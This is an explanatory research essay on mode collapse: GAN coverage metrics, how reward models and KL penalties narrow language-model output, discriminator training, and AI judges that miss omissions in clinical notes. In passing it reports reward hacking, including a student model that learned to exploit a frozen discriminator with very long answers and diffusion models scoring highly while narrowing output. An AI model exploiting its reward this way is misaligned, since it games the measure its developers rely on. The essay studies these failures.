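Most datasets don't come with a list of modes, so researchers have to estimate coverage in some other way. In 2018 Mehdi Sajjadi and colleagues proposed grouping real and generated images into clusters and comparing how often each cluster occurs. If cluster c contains a share p(c) of the real images and g(c) of the generated ones, then

precision(λ) = sum over c of min(λp(c), g(c))

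recall(λ) = sum over c of min(p(c), g(c)/λ)

Varying λ from near zero to very large values traces a curve of precision and recall. Suppose the real data is half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes only cats. Precision can reach 1, but recall never exceeds 0.5. If the generator makes 10% dogs, recall can reach 1 because both kinds are present, but at λ = 1 precision and recall are both only 0.6. The curve distinguishes a mode the generator never produces from one it produces too rarely. However, if the clustering put cats and dogs in the same cluster, the missing dogs would not affect the curve.

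Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced a version without clusters in 2019, which works as follows:

1. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images usually lie close together.
2. Around each generated image, draw a sphere just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Together, these spheres approximate the region that the generator can produce.
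3. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere.
4. For precision, draw the spheres around real images and count the share of generated images inside them.

Unusual generated images can greatly inflate recall. Suppose a generator makes thousands of cats and a few strange images halfway between a cat and a dog. The strange images have no close neighbours, so their spheres are huge and may contain many real dogs. The test would then count those dogs as covered, even though the generator can't produce a dog.

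In 2020, Muhammad Ferjad Naeem and colleagues proposed a coverage score that draws spheres only around real images and measures the share of them that contain at least one generated image. A strange generated image can therefore no longer create a huge sphere. They also replaced precision with density, which gives a generated image more credit if it falls inside several real images' spheres.

Even perfect generators don't quite reach full coverage. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the chance that all k nearest neighbours of a real image are also real, leaving no generated image in its sphere, is about (1/2)^k. If k is 5, expected coverage is about 97%. Dropping a mode that makes up 1% of the data would lower coverage by only about one percentage point, so it would be easy to miss without looking at the uncovered images. Coverage, like recall, also depends on the network that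 supplies the features. If the network gives almost the same features to churches with and without people, a generator can drop the people and barely lower either score.

### Training a classifier on generated images

In 2019, Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals proposed a more practical test called the classification accuracy score. They trained an image classifier entirely on labelled images from a generator and then tested it on real photographs. If the generator produced lorries only from the front, the classifier would probably fail to recognise lorries from the side.

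One of the generators tested was BigGAN-deep, then among the best GANs for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on its images correctly labelled about 43% of real photographs, compared with about 73% for one trained on real photographs. The accuracy for each class also shows which classes the generator did worst on.

The gap reflects more than omissions, because distorted images or images of the wrong class would also lower accuracy, although BigGAN-deep's images generally looked good. The score also misses omissions that don't affect classification. For example, a classifier could still learn to recognise churches from generated images that never included people.

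### How a good score can hide missing modes

Researchers usually rank image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which applies the same formula as Bau and colleagues' segmentation score to features from an image classifier called Inception instead of pixel counts. FID takes variety into account, but it compares only means and covariances, so two quite different distributions can get a perfect score.

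For example, suppose there is a single feature, and the real data has five clusters:

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Share of generated images | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance between them is zero, even though the generator has dropped three of the five clusters, which contain half the real data. An exact match like this is unlikely with the 2,048 features FID normally uses, but a low FID still can't rule out missing modes, and a high one doesn't identify them.

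FID can even improve when a generator's variety falls. BigGAN, the model that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced in 2018, allows users to trade variety for quality with a "truncation trick". During sampling, the program redraws any noise value that is too far from zero, so the images stay closer to the generator's most typical output. Brock and colleagues reported these results for images 128 pixels wide:

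| Sampling setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 98.8 |
| Truncation with the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 |
| Truncation that matches real photographs' Inception Score | 9.6 | 166.3 |
| Truncation with the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

FID initially improves because the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety. The deeper version of BigGAN didn't show this improvement. The Inception Score, another common measure, keeps rising until BigGAN scores higher than real photographs. It rewards images that a classifier can label confidently, but it doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a class when the generator is given the class label.

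Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, examined whether later GANs with excellent scores, including StyleGAN-XL (FID 1.94 on ImageNet), had learned the real distribution. They searched for noise that would make StyleGAN-XL reproduce each of its training images and, for comparison, images it had generated. The search recovered the generated images almost exactly, but the error for training images was generally about ten times as large. When they tried to reproduce a photograph of a bird, they often got a realistic picture of a different bird.

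This shows that the GAN can't produce most of its training photographs, but not that it has dropped any kind of bird. A generator might never reproduce a particular photograph of a heron and still produce herons in every pose. A version trained only on herons reconstructed many sports cars about as accurately as herons, mainly by keeping the background and removing the car. The distance from a photograph to the nearest possible output is therefore a poor guide to what a GAN normally produces.

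Friedman and Weiss therefore also estimated the probability that GANs assign to real images they haven't seen. A GAN doesn't provide this directly, so they added a little random noise to its output and estimated how likely the noisy output was to match each image. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a much better FID than an older GAN, BigGAN-DiffAug (1.88 against 8.7), but a worse average log-likelihood (−7.27 bits per dimension against −6.68). A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, had a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN-XL (2.92) but a much better log-likelihood (−2.99).

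Low likelihood is a warning sign of dropped modes, because maximum likelihood training strongly penalises them. But small mismatches in texture or position can also lower likelihood, and the added noise is a crude assumption. Friedman and Weiss consider likelihood most useful for comparing GANs with one another, so the comparison between the two GANs is better evidence than the comparison with diffusion. The GAN comparison shows that a large improvement in FID needn't bring the generator closer to the real distribution by another reasonable measure.

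### Does scale solve the problem?

These omissions may have affected only small or badly trained GANs. This question came up on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. Barak had called the risk of a bad equilibrium between jointly trained models, as in GANs, well understood. He later clarified that he meant researchers understood it to be a problem, not that they knew how to solve it. In reply, the pseudonymous AI writer gwern asked for evidence that BigGAN's scale didn't solve mode dropping, and for evidence against Brock's explanation that modes disappear because training batches aren't diverse enough.

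The BigGAN paper supports this view less than gwern's comment suggests. Increasing the number of images per batch from 256 to 2,048 raised the Inception Score by 46% and reduced FID from 18.65 to 12.39. Brock and colleagues "conjecture that this is a result of each batch covering more modes", but they didn't test this, and the Inception Score barely registers missing variety within classes. They also found that BigGAN drew dogs much better than crowds, which are rarer in ImageNet and depend more on large-scale structure.

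BigGAN's training eventually collapsed on ImageNet, so the researchers used versions saved beforehand. On 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M collection, training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. But stable training doesn't show that the generator covered the data. Its FID was 13.75, while real images that it hadn't trained on scored 1.94. The gap is large enough that missing modes and poor image quality could both be substantial, but FID can't separate them.

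In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, written around 2022, gwern argues that GANs lost favour largely through historical accident, and that larger datasets fix their instability. Besides BigGAN, the essay describes experiments in which gwern and others trained two kinds of GAN on about 110 million mixed images. Neither became unstable, though one produced mostly "suggestive blobs" and a bug limited the quality of the other. These experiments are useful evidence that large datasets don't make GAN training impossible, but they provide little evidence about mode dropping. In the essay, gwern counts a bias towards precision over recall as an advantage of GANs, because most users would rather have good images from most of the distribution than poor images from nearly all of it.

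The classification accuracy score is the best evidence against the claim that BigGAN's scale was enough. BigGAN-deep's images left out or distorted so much of ImageNet that a classifier trained on them was about 30 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real images. Google didn't release the BigGAN model trained on JFT-300M, so nobody outside the company could run the same test on it.

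Barak also compared GAN collapse with over-optimisation, in which, as Lambert describes it, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the policy's answers peaks and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote a paper on over-optimisation, and one of them replied that mode collapse seemed largely unrelated. The reward model in their experiments learned only from the original policy's answers, whereas a discriminator constantly trains on new ones. The distinction is sound, since over-optimisation happens when a critic gives bad answers high scores, and a generator can drop modes even when its critic scores everything correctly. But policies trained against reward models may still lose variety, because two unrelated problems can occur in the same system.

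BigGAN also shows that a discriminator may generalize poorly to real images outside its training set. Brock and colleagues found that theirs correctly classified more than 98% of the real images it had trained on, but only 50–55% of other real images, which is no better than guessing. They argue that this is acceptable because the discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful signal during training. A reward model has to generalize beyond its training data, because it scores answers that nobody has compared before.

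GANs have continued to improve, although most large image generators now use other designs, mainly diffusion. In 2023 Minguk Kang and colleagues trained GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with about a billion parameters, which supports gwern's view that GANs can train at that scale. Huang and colleagues' 2025 GAN covered every mode of Stacked MNIST, so a GAN needn't drop modes that are equally common and easy to draw. People in front of churches are harder because they appear in only some of the photographs and are difficult to draw well.

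## Does a reward model notice that whole kinds of answer have disappeared?

A reward model can't detect that whole kinds of answer have disappeared, because it scores one answer at a time. It gives a comedy the same score whether the policy writes comedies half the time or every time. Other parts of training have to keep tragedies from disappearing, mainly the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty helps, but tragedies can still become rare if comedies score even slightly higher.

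### What a score depends on

After training, a reward model is a fixed function r(x, y) of a prompt x and an answer y. Its input doesn't include how often the policy gives that answer, so the thousandth copy of an answer gets the same score as the first. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that developers see the reward improve and individual answers score highly, while the collapse in variety shows up only in measures of the whole distribution, which most training runs don't include.

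Collecting new comparisons on the current policy doesn't necessarily help, because a labeler's choice between two comedies contains no information about tragedies.

A discriminator that keeps training alongside the policy does respond to overproduction. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied a small "student" model that learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Their discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model. They show that its ideal score is

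r*(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

Here τ is how often the teacher gives the answer, q is how often it appears among the student answers used to train the discriminator, and c is the same for all answers to a prompt. Suppose half the teacher's stories are tragedies and half are comedies, while the student's are 10% tragedies and 90% comedies. If we leave out c, a tragedy scores log(0.5/0.1), or 1.6, and a comedy scores log(0.5/0.9), or −0.6. This gap of 2.2 pushes the student towards tragedies and disappears once the proportions match. A frozen reward model's scores can't change in this way.

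### What the penalty preserves

Developers usually train a policy π to maximise its average score minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy follows in four steps:

1. Write out the penalty as a sum over answers: J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
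2. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), move it inside the logarithm: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*.

So the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

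The bracket in the first step shows how the penalty partly makes up for what the reward model lacks. If the policy gives an answer more often than the reference does, the logarithm rises and the net reward falls. But the penalty compares the policy with the reference policy, not with human writing or what users need. If the reference rarely writes tragedies, the penalty does nothing to make them more common.

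Suppose the reference model writes 10% tragedies and 90% comedies, the reward model scores every tragedy 0.2 below every comedy, and β is 0.1. Each tragedy's probability is multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, relative to a comedy's. The weights are then 0.0135 for tragedies and 0.9 for comedies, so tragedies fall to about 1.5% of the output. That is a drop of about 85%, even though under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.2 means that a person would choose the comedy only 55% of the time.

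The table gives the tragedies' share for other values of β and other scores.

| β | Tragedies score 0.2 lower | Same score | Tragedies score 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0% | 10% | effectively 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers are otherwise equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. But reward models use different scales, so values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable.

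*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty never reduces an answer's ideal probability to exactly zero if the reference can produce that answer, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But this guarantee has little practical value when the remaining probability is tiny. In the bottom row of the table, tragedies keep a share of about 10⁻⁸⁸.

The example also assumed that all tragedies score the same. If half of them score as well as comedies and the other half score 0.4 lower, the average gap is still 0.2, but tragedies make up 5.4% of the output instead of 1.5%. Nearly all of those tragedies come from the high-scoring half, so a kind of answer can remain in the output but lose most of its variety.

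### Training without the penalty

If β is zero, the objective is the average score, and the best policy gives only top-scoring answers. The size of a score gap no longer matters, so even if every tragedy scored only 0.001 below every comedy, the best policy would write no tragedies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, an early analysis, calls this distribution collapse and describes it as a flaw in the objective itself.

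When two answers get exactly the same score, any mixture of them has the same average score. The objective therefore doesn't favour dropping either one, but it also doesn't bring back an answer that training has already made rare.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average score, and that researchers have put too much blame on poor exploration and weak penalties. On its account, the penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers must tune it carefully. This fits the table, where the same 0.2 gap is nearly harmless at one setting and removes tragedies altogether at another.

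### What happens to trained models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early careful test of whether models lose variety in practice. It compared 7-billion-parameter language models before and after training against a reward model. Before this training, the models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions.

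Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured their variety in three ways. They counted the different word sequences, compared the answers' meanings using a language model's embeddings (numerical representations of text), and checked how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other. Training against the reward model substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same input, despite a penalty with β of 0.05. On some measures, answers to different inputs also became more alike.

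Later work suggests that much of the loss can occur before preference training begins. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings:

| Version of Tulu 3 | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
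| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Each stage roughly halved the variety, but supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't involve a learned critic, caused the larger drop in percentage points. The preference training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO aims at the same ideal policy π*, so it still pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers.

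Other models follow a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. The example answers may also be repetitive. The paper on character names also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

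Training against a reward model can increase one sort of variety while reducing another. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The variety of word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.5, while variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. There was no clear loss of whole kinds of answer, as the average number of distinct kinds went from 4.0 to 3.9 or 4.0, well within the margin of error.

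*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made a broader claim, that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, even across different models. Its best-known example was that metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those answers and found that they didn't fall into two clusters. They also criticised the use of similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline, since two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, similarity across models wouldn't show that reward models caused it, because models share much of their training data.

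The same problem appears in image generators. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models trained on human preferences can score highly on automatic reward metrics while producing a narrow range of images. The paper calls this preference mode collapse and regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits faults in its reward. Some of the images are also overexposed, an error of commission that a better reward model could penalise. The narrow range of styles would remain a problem even if every image deserved its score.

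Language models can often still produce the answers they have stopped giving, unlike the GANs that Bau and colleagues studied. No input would have made the church GAN produce large human figures, for example. Zhang and colleagues asked language models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. With this prompt, the variety of Tulu 3's poems stayed at about 30% through all the stages of training. Models asked directly to name a US state kept giving answers like California and Texas, but they named many more states with the new prompt.

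### Loss that comes from the scores

Zhang and colleagues argue that labelers prefer typical text, and that reward models learn this preference from them. They call it typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

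π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent on π_ref is greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the reference model produces one 90% of the time and the other 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the weights become 0.81 and 0.01, so the rarer joke falls to 1.2% of the output.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers tested whether people rated an answer as more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

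However, equally correct answers can differ in other ways. Clear writing, for example, may be both more useful and more predictable, and if so, some of the effect reflects quality rather than bias. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for π*, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The evidence for a positive α is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of narrowing.

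If labelers do have this bias, a more accurate reward model won't remove it. The 2026 paper on over-dispersion notes that a perfect estimate of people's preferences would include their taste for the conventional, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem.

### Loss that comes from the optimizer

The formula for π* describes the best policy, but training may not find it. When all good answers have the same score, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Any further narrowing among them must come from the training process.

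GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. They repeated this with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most of these settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, and the rest settled on 2. The objective has the same ideal ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, so it can't explain why some runs settled on 1 and others on 2.

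A simple calculation suggests how the collapse begins. In the most basic policy-gradient method, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. The average update to an answer's logit is proportional to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose a model outputs "1" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time, and something invalid otherwise. If both valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. The average update is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for "1" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "2", so the more common answer gains faster even though both have the same reward. Eide and colleagues found a similar effect in GANs, where common modes dominated the updates. Once all the outputs are valid, the average update is zero, but chance differences between batches can still make one answer more common, and a weak penalty may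 not correct this. Real language models share parameters between answers, so this example only roughly describes their training.

Better scores alone wouldn't have prevented this collapse, because the scores were already perfectly fair to both answers.

### Language models trained against a discriminator

Some developers now train language models against a discriminator that they keep updating, much as in a GAN. Two differences should make mode dropping less likely than it was for images. A GAN can only change its images gradually, but reinforcement learning can raise the probability of any complete answer that the policy has sampled, so a policy that still writes an occasional tragedy can learn to write more. Training also usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a wide range of answers. But a policy that never samples a tragedy gets no score for one.

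The most relevant evidence comes from *Right in the Right Way*, in which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories, using an AI judge that compared each story with one by a human. They trained one version on the judge's verdicts alone. In another, stories that beat the human's earned a reward equal to a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human had written them. As with the overproduced cats in the GAN example, an ideal discriminator gives comedies lower scores, and therefore lower rewards, if the model writes too many of them.

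To measure variety, Damani and colleagues had a language model label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Training on the judge alone narrowed the range of features. Adding the discriminator made the stories substantially more diverse and closer to the human distribution. They also won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2% before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that an updated discriminator can protect variety that a fixed AI judge doesn't. But the measures score each feature separately and then average the scores, so they could miss the loss of a combination such as slow-paced comedies. The discriminator also worked from compressed descriptions of the stories, so it couldn't protect variety in anything the descriptions left out.

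Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found some mode-seeking in a toy version of their method. The teacher produced numbers from 0 to 9 in a distribution with several peaks, and the student could only produce a single bell curve. Ordinary imitation spread the student's output over all the numbers, while training against a discriminator concentrated it on the peaks the student could easily reach. The student was too simple to match every peak, so the result doesn't show that a large language model would drop kinds of answer it can produce.

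Ye and colleagues defend this behaviour as useful, because their discriminator-trained language models also got better marks from GPT-4o than models trained by imitation. When they froze the discriminator instead of updating it, the student model learned within about 300 training steps to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training with the updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. Updating the discriminator clearly helped against a commission error, but the experiment didn't measure whether kinds of answer were missing.

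Forgetting, which made some GANs cycle between modes, remains a concern for these discriminators. Ma and colleagues give the example of a policy that switches from making up answers to refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the latest output may then forget how to penalise made-up answers. To prevent this, they take half of each discriminator batch from earlier comparisons. This raised the student's win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator did worse than chance once instead of six times.

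The older comparisons also make the discriminator respond less strongly to what the policy is overproducing now. In one of the paper's worked examples, the score gap in favour of an underproduced answer shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01. This is a reasonable tradeoff for stability, since the discriminator still scores the underproduced answer higher.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also store old answers to stop their critic from forgetting. The critic compares a policy's answer with an expert's and can declare a tie. A small model trained this way reached 41.3% accuracy on a set of maths problems, but only 35.4% without the stored answers. A larger one won 25% of comparisons with expert poems, versus 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. These results show that the training works well, but a policy could get the same win rate by writing one kind of poem every time.

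Robotics researchers ran into this problem earlier in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator compares an agent's actions with an expert's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, reports that the original method collapses when the demonstrations mix several strategies, and describes the agent as averaging them into behaviour that no expert would show. If half the demonstrators drive left around an obstacle and half drive right, the average goes straight into it. This failure differs from mode dropping in a GAN, which still reproduces the remaining modes well, but the separate strategies disappear in both cases.

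### When the loss matters

For many prompts, such as a question about the capital of Australia, one good answer is enough. In Liu's study, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers with only one meaning after preference training. This is a good result for the questions where that meaning is correct.

A drop in variety does not by itself show that valid kinds of answer have gone missing, because narrowing also removes bad answers. If the reference gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and the reward model scores it 0.2 lower, the earlier calculation applies and errors fall to 1.5%. Some measures of variety would count this as a loss. One of the three that Kirk and colleagues used gives a higher score when a model's answers contradict each other, so a model that stops contradicting itself appears less diverse. They also found that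 models trained against a reward model handled unfamiliar inputs better than models given only supervised fine-tuning.

The loss of variety matters more when people use many outputs together. The 2026 paper on over-dispersion cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, so readers of the whole collection got less variety.

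Lost variety also matters when developers use a model's output as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions each, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the questions with worked solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy on maths tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompts, but rose to 37.5% when they came from the most effective of the prompts designed for variety.

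Variety also matters for repeated attempts at a hard problem, because ten attempts that all use the same mistaken method are little better than one. It matters during reinforcement learning too, because a policy can only learn from a better method if it sometimes tries it.

Users can get some missing answers by asking for them. Someone who wants a tragedy can request one, but someone who asks how to deal with a debt may not know about an option the model never mentions.

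## Do AI judges notice what a single answer leaves out?

AI judges often miss what a single answer leaves out, even when they have the source document, although they are good at spotting false statements. The most detailed evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who studied missing content, such as an unrecorded allergy, in AI-written clinical notes.

### How to plant an omission

To test whether a judge notices omissions, researchers need notes that are known to lack a particular fact. Doctors' own notes aren't a reliable standard. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 of them with their transcripts, using two public collections of acted and simulated consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

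They therefore built their own set of 500 pairs, each with one clean note and one flawed copy:

1. A model read the transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts that a complete note should contain. Further model calls removed unsupported and trivial items.
2. Models corrected the existing note until it matched the list. This became the clean note.
3. The researchers mapped every place where the clean note stated each fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once.
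4. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy lacked one fact. In the other 202, it contained an added or altered statement.
5. For the newer omission pairs, a panel of models from different families checked that the fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the final check. The others failed mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also made partial removals on purpose. In 57 of the 293 omission pairs behind the main results, a full restatement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note, so a reader could reasonably argue that nothing is missing.

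Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. One is paired discrimination, which measures how often a judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean copy, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, one judge scored the note with the omission lower than the clean copy in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

A hospital wouldn't have a clean copy to compare with, so the second measure is how often a judge flags a note with omissions when shown only that note. This rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often the judge flags a clean note. A judge that flags 40% of notes with omissions is useless if it also flags 40% of clean ones.

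### What the judges caught

The researchers tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the results combined.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Flagged notes with omissions | Flagged clean notes |
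|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
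| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The lowest omission scores are unsurprising, since nobody asked the first four judges to look for omissions. The other four are a fairer test, and they still did little better than guessing.

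The best of the eight reached 0.683 when the missing fact was critical and 0.568 when it was peripheral. It reached 0.690 when no trace of the fact remained, so the disputable cases, where the answer still restated the fact elsewhere, don't explain the poor results.

None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The two that flagged about 40% of notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the clean ones. One note omitted the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the best judge passed it in all three runs.

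All eight judges used the same GPT model, with reasoning turned off and its answer length limited. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match the time and money that companies usually spend on such checks. They then gave two of the eight sets of instructions to a Gemini model. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap remained.

However, the Gemini judge did flag some single notes correctly. When asked to score support and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. Counting any score below 10 as a flag would have raised those rates to 44.9% and 9.6%. The researchers found that threshold after seeing the results, so it might not work as well on other notes. Reasoning also couldn't be turned off completely in the Gemini model, which may account for some of the improvement.

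A large reasoning budget raised the GPT judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of pairs. Its score on added and altered content also rose, and the gap between the two scores widened, although the set had only 20 pairs with added or altered content. The poor results on single notes are therefore better evidence of how a judge that uses little compute performs than of what the best current models could do.

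The judges also did better on real notes from commercial scribes. A real note often lacks several facts, which gives a judge more chances to notice an omission. Even so, the best of the eight judges flagged only 29.9% of 87 notes with a verified omission. It also flagged 9.8% of 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found no errors.

### How far to trust the clinical results

Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the study recommends a Composo method. The company therefore has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. Fox is also the physician who checked samples of the material. However, the researchers released the notes, instructions and judgements, and they included a judge that Composo itself uses, which did badly on omissions.

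The omissions also weren't checked against any outside source. Models were used to set what each note should contain, and a clinician might leave out some of those facts on purpose. The evidence on added and altered content is stronger because the best judge also did well on MEDEC, a collection of medical texts in which physicians not involved in the study labelled the errors.

Other research mostly supports this. Fox and colleagues cite DeLucia and colleagues, who found that judges of completeness in medical chatbot answers performed at chance or only slightly better. They also cite a perturbation study by Dahlberg and colleagues, in which a clinical judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a study of mental health chatbots, though with a different task and measure.

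### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried to improve the judges while still having them read a note and give one verdict. Asking about completeness, using scores instead of yes or no, and combining eight answers each helped slightly. Together, these changes raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judges still couldn't reliably flag single notes.

Changing the judge's instructions had mixed results. The instructions for Composo's judge included "Omissions are NOT errors". With this exclusion deleted, the judge flagged 13.1% of the notes with omissions, down from 16.4%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6% while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

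A higher detection rate can be misleading. The errors in the MEDEC texts are all wrong statements, not omissions. When the researchers told a judge to check for completeness as well, it flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. The added instruction did not make the judge any better at telling flawed texts from correct ones.

They also used GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions. It tries a set of instructions on examples, has a model rewrite them after reading an account of the mistakes, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. In the main search, the winning instructions for the best judge improved its paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations the program hadn't used.

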